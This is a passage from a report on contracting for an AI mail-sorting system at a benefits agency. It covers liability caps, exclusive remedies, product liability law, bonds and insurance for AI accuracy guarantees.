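| 91% | $435,720 | $400,000 | $35,720 |
| 90% | $544,650 | $400,000 | $144,650 |

The supplier reaches the cap at about 91.3%, but the agency has to accept any system that scores 90% or more. Clifford Chance calls this a "cap gap" and advises plant buyers to check for one. The gap widens if the system is also late. If the supplier has already paid $400,000 for delay, the combined cap leaves only $200,000 for poor performance, which the supplier reaches at 93.2%.

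Raising the cap to 27.3% of the price would cover the whole gap. If the agency collects damages yearly, a cap of $200,000 a year would be better, because the supplier would still have money at stake in the third year.

The agency could instead raise the minimum to 91.4%. It would then have to test 398 documents instead of 221 to tell a 95% system from a 91.4% one while keeping the same risks of error, which would add $177 to the marking cost. But a higher minimum helps only if the agency is still willing to reject a system at 91%.

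The third repair is to lower the price. For full compensation if the system reaches only 90%, the agency would need a discount of about $181,000. That is more than the gap because the cap is 20% of the price and falls with it. No supplier confident of reaching 95% would agree to that discount. If both sides put the chance of a 90% system at one in ten, a discount of about $15,000 would be fair. The agency would then bear the risk itself, so this suits a buyer that can absorb a bad result.

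### What the agreed damages settle

Suppliers often want the agreed damages to be the buyer's only remedy. McNair explains that contractors ask for such an exclusive remedies clause so that they know in advance what they could owe. The buyer then risks going uncompensated for any loss that doesn't have its own clause. If a plant passes its tests on time and a design fault appears later, a buyer limited to delay and performance damages may get nothing.

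Suppose the supplier pays the agency damages for a three-point shortfall, and the agency then discovers that the system has been copying medical details into the wrong claimants' files. The payment for misfiled letters shouldn't settle a claim over the medical details, but the supplier can fairly refuse to pay twice for the same clerk's time. The contract could make the agreed damages the only remedy for the cost of correcting documents, and leave the agency free to make other claims and to terminate if performance falls below 90%.

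An exclusive remedies clause is also risky if a court strikes out the rate of agreed damages, so the agency should add McNair's fallback clause, which would let it claim its proven loss up to the original limit. The fallback clause also protects the supplier. The law is unsettled, but McNair thinks that if a court rejects the rate, the cap on agreed damages probably no longer applies. Without the fallback clause, a supplier that successfully challenged the rate might owe more than if it had paid the agreed damages.

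Plant contracts usually also exclude consequential loss, which doesn't flow directly from the breach, though the parties may have had it in mind when they signed. A clerk's time is a direct loss, but it is less clear how a court would classify the compensation the agency pays a family evicted while its appeal sat with the wrong team. McNair recommends stating in the contract that agreed damages can include consequential loss, and says most contractors accept this because the rate is fixed. For losses the rate doesn't cover, the agency should list the costs it expects to recover, such as temporary staff, letters to affected claimants and compensation owed to them.

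The caps should not apply at all in some cases. Plant contracts commonly make exceptions for fraud, wilful misconduct and breach of the intellectual property warranties. They also commonly make an exception when a plant still hasn't reached its minimum performance by the time delay damages reach their cap. Without that exception, a supplier whose system was stuck at 85% could owe its $400,000 for delay and lose little more by giving up. The agency might also specify that secretly replacing the model, or withdrawing the staff who check documents, counts as wilful misconduct.

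Other risks need a higher cap rather than unlimited liability. Morgan Lewis would keep ordinary defects in AI work under the general cap and set separate caps for infringement, breaches of confidentiality, data protection and regulatory violations. Bridge and colleagues want no cap on the supplier's duty to cover infringement claims, because the sums are so hard to predict. If the supplier insists on a cap, they advise the customer to ask for one far above the general cap.

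### Losses that a rate per error misses

The $4 rate is an average, and the agency would probably base it on a few hundred errors that its clerks corrected. Suppose one error in 10,000 costs $50,000, for example because it exposes a witness's address. Such errors add $5 to the true average, more than doubling it, yet a sample of 300 errors has only about a 3% chance of containing one. At 95% accuracy, the system would make about five such errors a year.

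Raising the rate to $9 would be a poor solution. The agency would have little evidence to support the figure if the supplier challenged it as a penalty, and the damages would still cover only errors beyond the 5% that the guarantee allows. The agency should leave rare, large losses out of the rate and claim them separately, under a higher cap. The contract needs to state whether the supplier is liable for such losses even when overall accuracy is 95%, because if it isn't, the agency has accepted all five.

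A warranty on accuracy over a whole year can leave the buyer uncompensated for a run of errors with a common cause. An AI system is "systematic", as Munich Re's *aiSure* puts it, and keeps making the same mistake until somebody finds and fixes it. Suppose a system that is normally 96% accurate misreads a new form and misfiles 10,000 copies in a week. Its accuracy for the year falls to 95%, so the supplier owes nothing.

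Those 10,000 errors may cost the agency much more than 10,000 spread over the year. If its clerks can correct 2,000 documents a week and normally have about 1,000 to correct, they will need ten weeks to clear the backlog, while claimants miss deadlines. The contract could treat a large batch of linked errors as a separate incident. If there were more than, say, 2,000 in a week, the supplier would have to stop the affected part of the system and pay for the extra staff, whatever the yearly score.

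A shared cause can also affect the supplier's ability to pay. If a supplier runs the same software for 20 agencies on the same terms, and a change to the model lowers performance to 90% at all of them for a year, the supplier owes $4 million at once. A contractor with 20 plants is very unlikely to have all of them fall short in the same year.

### Claimants and product liability

The $4 also covers only the agency's cost of having a clerk move a misfiled letter. It doesn't compensate the claimant, who may lose a month's rent if the error leads to a wrongly refused claim. Suppliers' caps shift the remaining loss to the organisations that use AI, and from them to consumers, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

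Even a contract written for buyers may leave this loss with the agency. Bridge and colleagues require the customer to reimburse the supplier for claims arising from use by the customer's own clients, unless the supplier broke the contract. A supplier that achieves the guaranteed 95% has kept its promise, so the agency would have to cover claims over the remaining errors.

The agency can reduce the problem by setting a higher rate where errors do the most harm. If accuracy on its 10,000 yearly eviction appeals fell from the guaranteed 99% to 98%, the extra 100 errors would cost the supplier only $400 at the ordinary rate. If the agency made a $500 hardship payment for each extra error and the contract required the supplier to reimburse it, the supplier would owe $50,000. The payments would also give claimants some money, while ordinary damages go only to the agency.

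Product liability law gives injured people their own claim, and a cap in a contract between other parties doesn't limit it. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even if the supplier runs it online. The maker is liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, and the developer of a defective model can be liable as the maker of a component. The maker also remains responsible for defects caused by updates under its control. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, a court can presume the product was defective once the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

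This would help few of the agency's claimants. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so someone who became ill after losing a disability payment might have a claim. But the directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss, such as a month's missing benefits. It matters much more for AI in cars or medical devices.

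American product liability law also concentrates on injury and property damage. Many scholars in the field think AI's opacity will usually prevent victims from proving negligence or a defect, and conclude that sellers should be strictly liable. In an abstract reproduced on LexBlog, Mark Geistfeld argues that the usual theory favours strict liability too heavily. Under either view, a claimant whose benefit goes unpaid will mostly have to rely on the agency's appeal process, so the agency needs the contract to provide money for correcting such errors.

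### Making sure the supplier can pay

A cap of $545,000 is worth little if the supplier has only $50,000 in the bank. A bank guarantee, or bond, is usually 5–15% of the price, which here would be $100,000 to $300,000. According to McNair, the right percentage depends partly on how much of the price the buyer still holds when it is most likely to need the bond. It also depends on the contractor's reliability, any other security, the bond's price and how new the technology is.

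The agency can keep its exposure small by settling damages every year. A vendor whose system is at 90% then owes at most $200,000 at a time. If the agency pays each quarter's fee of about $167,000 in arrears and withholds the last payment each year until it has the test results, it needs only another $33,000 of security. A 5% bond would more than cover that. If the agency paid the whole price in advance and settled damages only at the end, it would need security for three years of damages.

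Retained payments are simple, but the supplier has to pay its staff and its bills for model use while it waits for the money. A bond lets the supplier keep its income, although a bank may ask a young company to deposit most of the guaranteed amount, which ties up cash just as retention does. A parent guarantee costs little if the supplier has a parent company with assets. A start-up usually has investors instead, who have generally invested on the understanding that they can lose only what they put in.

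The agency would need different protection for a subscription:

| Protection | Subscription to a general model | $2 million system from a small supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Damages per missing point | Rarely available | $40,000 a year |
| Cap | Usually 12 months' fees | $200,000 a year for accuracy, and more for data breaches |
| Exclusive remedies | Credits are often the only remedy for downtime, so the right to leave matters most | Only for the cost of correcting documents |
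| Bond | Not worth negotiating | 5–10%, if a bank will issue one at a reasonable price |
| Retained payment | Monthly payment in arrears, where the developer allows it | One quarter's fee |
| Parent guarantee | Of little use, since the developer is usually the large company | Only if a parent has assets |

### Insurance for missed accuracy

A small supplier can also buy insurance for its guarantee. The German reinsurer Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018, starting with cover for a fraud-detection model. Its product, aiSure, can pay the compensation a supplier owes a customer when the model misses its promised performance. Munich Re first examines how the supplier built and monitors the model, then estimates the chance of a shortfall from past results. The premium depends on the model's quality and stability, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

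In February 2026 the insurer Mosaic began selling a version with up to €15 million of cover. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of guarantees Mosaic might insure, such as a quality-control system that finds 95% of defects or a valuation tool that comes within 10% of the sale price. Mosaic writes the threshold into the policy and needs historical data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The benefits agency could supply this data by running the system on old mail whose correct categories the agency has checked.

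Other insurers cover the legal consequences of failures instead of the missed target itself:

| Insurance | When it pays | Limit | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re and Mosaic | Performance falls below the level guaranteed to a customer | €15 million | Leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to other policies |
| Armilla's liability policy | AI fails to perform as intended and causes damages | $25 million per organisation | Leaves losses from a cyberattack to a cyber policy when sold with Chaucer's |
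| AIUC's liability policy | Failures of AI agents | $50 million | Tied to an audit against AIUC's own standard |

Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re* lists the risks that the first policy does not cover. Armilla launched its policy with Chaucer, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, and raised the limit to $25 million the following January (Armilla, 2026). The policy covers false answers, gradual loss of accuracy and legal defence (Insurance Journal, 2025). Armilla also offers AI suppliers a performance guarantee backed by reinsurers, according to GARP, a risk managers' association. Only the performance guarantees closely match what the agency needs, because correcting misfiled letters seldom leads to a lawsuit.

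Munich Re also insures organisations against errors made by AI that they use themselves. In one example, a bank replaces its property valuers with AI, and Munich Re pays if the AI makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. The agency could buy something similar if no supplier would give it a guarantee. But the supplier would then have no money at stake, and a public body that can absorb a loss of $545,000 may not need the insurance.

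Insuring the supplier's guarantee can weaken it in the same way. If the insurer pays all the damages, the supplier can withdraw its checkers and save the $50,000 a year they cost, at least until its premium rises. The policy should therefore make the supplier pay roughly the first $60,000 of damages each year, which is about the amount needed to deter this. The agency should also ask that the insurer pay it directly, in case the supplier becomes insolvent.

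The agency should run a long trial even if the supplier has insured its guarantee, although Munich Re suggests that customers can then skip one. The agency can claim only for a shortfall that somebody has measured, and insurance money won't get benefits paid on time to someone wrongly refused them.

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. In the 461 combinations where they found a public position, insurers appeared to offer cover in 53%, exclude it in 20% and leave it unclear in the rest. They relied largely on marketing material and warn that the policies themselves probably cover less. None of the products publicly covered the combined losses if one widely used model failed and many policyholders claimed at once. Insurance works best when losses are independent, and two suppliers that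 use the same model may fail together.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

It is becoming less safe for a supplier to assume that its ordinary business insurance covers AI errors. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude injury, property damage and some other harms caused by generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for almost any use of AI. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

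An insurer that files an exclusion may not use it in every policy. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation RAND, which had no data on how many insurers had adopted Verisk's clauses. In that study, the largest group of insurers neither covered nor excluded AI explicitly. A supplier with such a policy may be able to claim, but is more likely to face a dispute over wording written before anyone considered whether it should cover AI.

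Insurers have little experience with AI claims. Allianz says confirmed AI losses are still fairly low, but many are recorded as cyber or product liability claims (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinated.

For now, the agency should read the supplier's insurance policy instead of accepting a certificate that says "technology liability". The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may narrow cover through a changed definition or a question on the application form, without adding a clause headed "AI exclusion". The agency should read the policy again at each renewal, because a three-year contract can outlast it.

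### Who pays for the guarantee

A sceptical buyer might object that the supplier will add the expected damages to its price. Suppose a bidder thinks there is a 20% chance that its system will reach only 92%, and that it will otherwise meet the guarantee. Its expected damages are about $65,400, so it raises its bid by at least that much. On average, the agency gets back the extra $65,400 it paid, but it also pays for the bond, the tests and any charge the bidder adds for taking the risk. McNair accepts that plant contractors also add expected damages to their prices.

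The objection isn't decisive, because the guarantee can change how the supplier behaves. Suppose $30,000 of extra testing before delivery would cut the chance of a shortfall from 20% to 5%. Under the guarantee, the supplier would save about $49,000 in expected damages, so it would do the testing. Without the guarantee, the supplier would pay for the testing while the agency got the benefit, so the supplier might skip it.

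The guarantee also affects which bidder wins. A supplier with a 5% chance of reaching only 92% has to add about $16,300 to its price, while one with a 40% chance has to add $130,700. The agency could ask every bidder for prices with and without the guarantee. A large difference would suggest that the bidder doubts its system, although a cautious small firm might also charge a lot for a risk that could ruin it.

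The objection is strongest for risks the supplier can't influence, such as a change in the benefit rules that makes letters harder to sort. The agency would be paying the supplier to bear a risk that the agency understands better and can better afford. It should keep those risks and use the guarantee to cover risks from the choice of model, the instructions and the human checks.

Comparing bids this way works only if every bidder expects to pay what it owes. A firm with $50,000 in assets and a 40% chance of a shortfall might add only $20,000 to its price for the guarantee, since it can lose no more than $50,000. Its bid would look almost as good as the one from the supplier with the 5% risk. If the agency required a $200,000 bond, a bank would examine the firm's accounts and either charge for the risk or refuse to issue the bond. The agency should therefore ask for evidence of the bond or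 insurance with the bids, before it compares prices.
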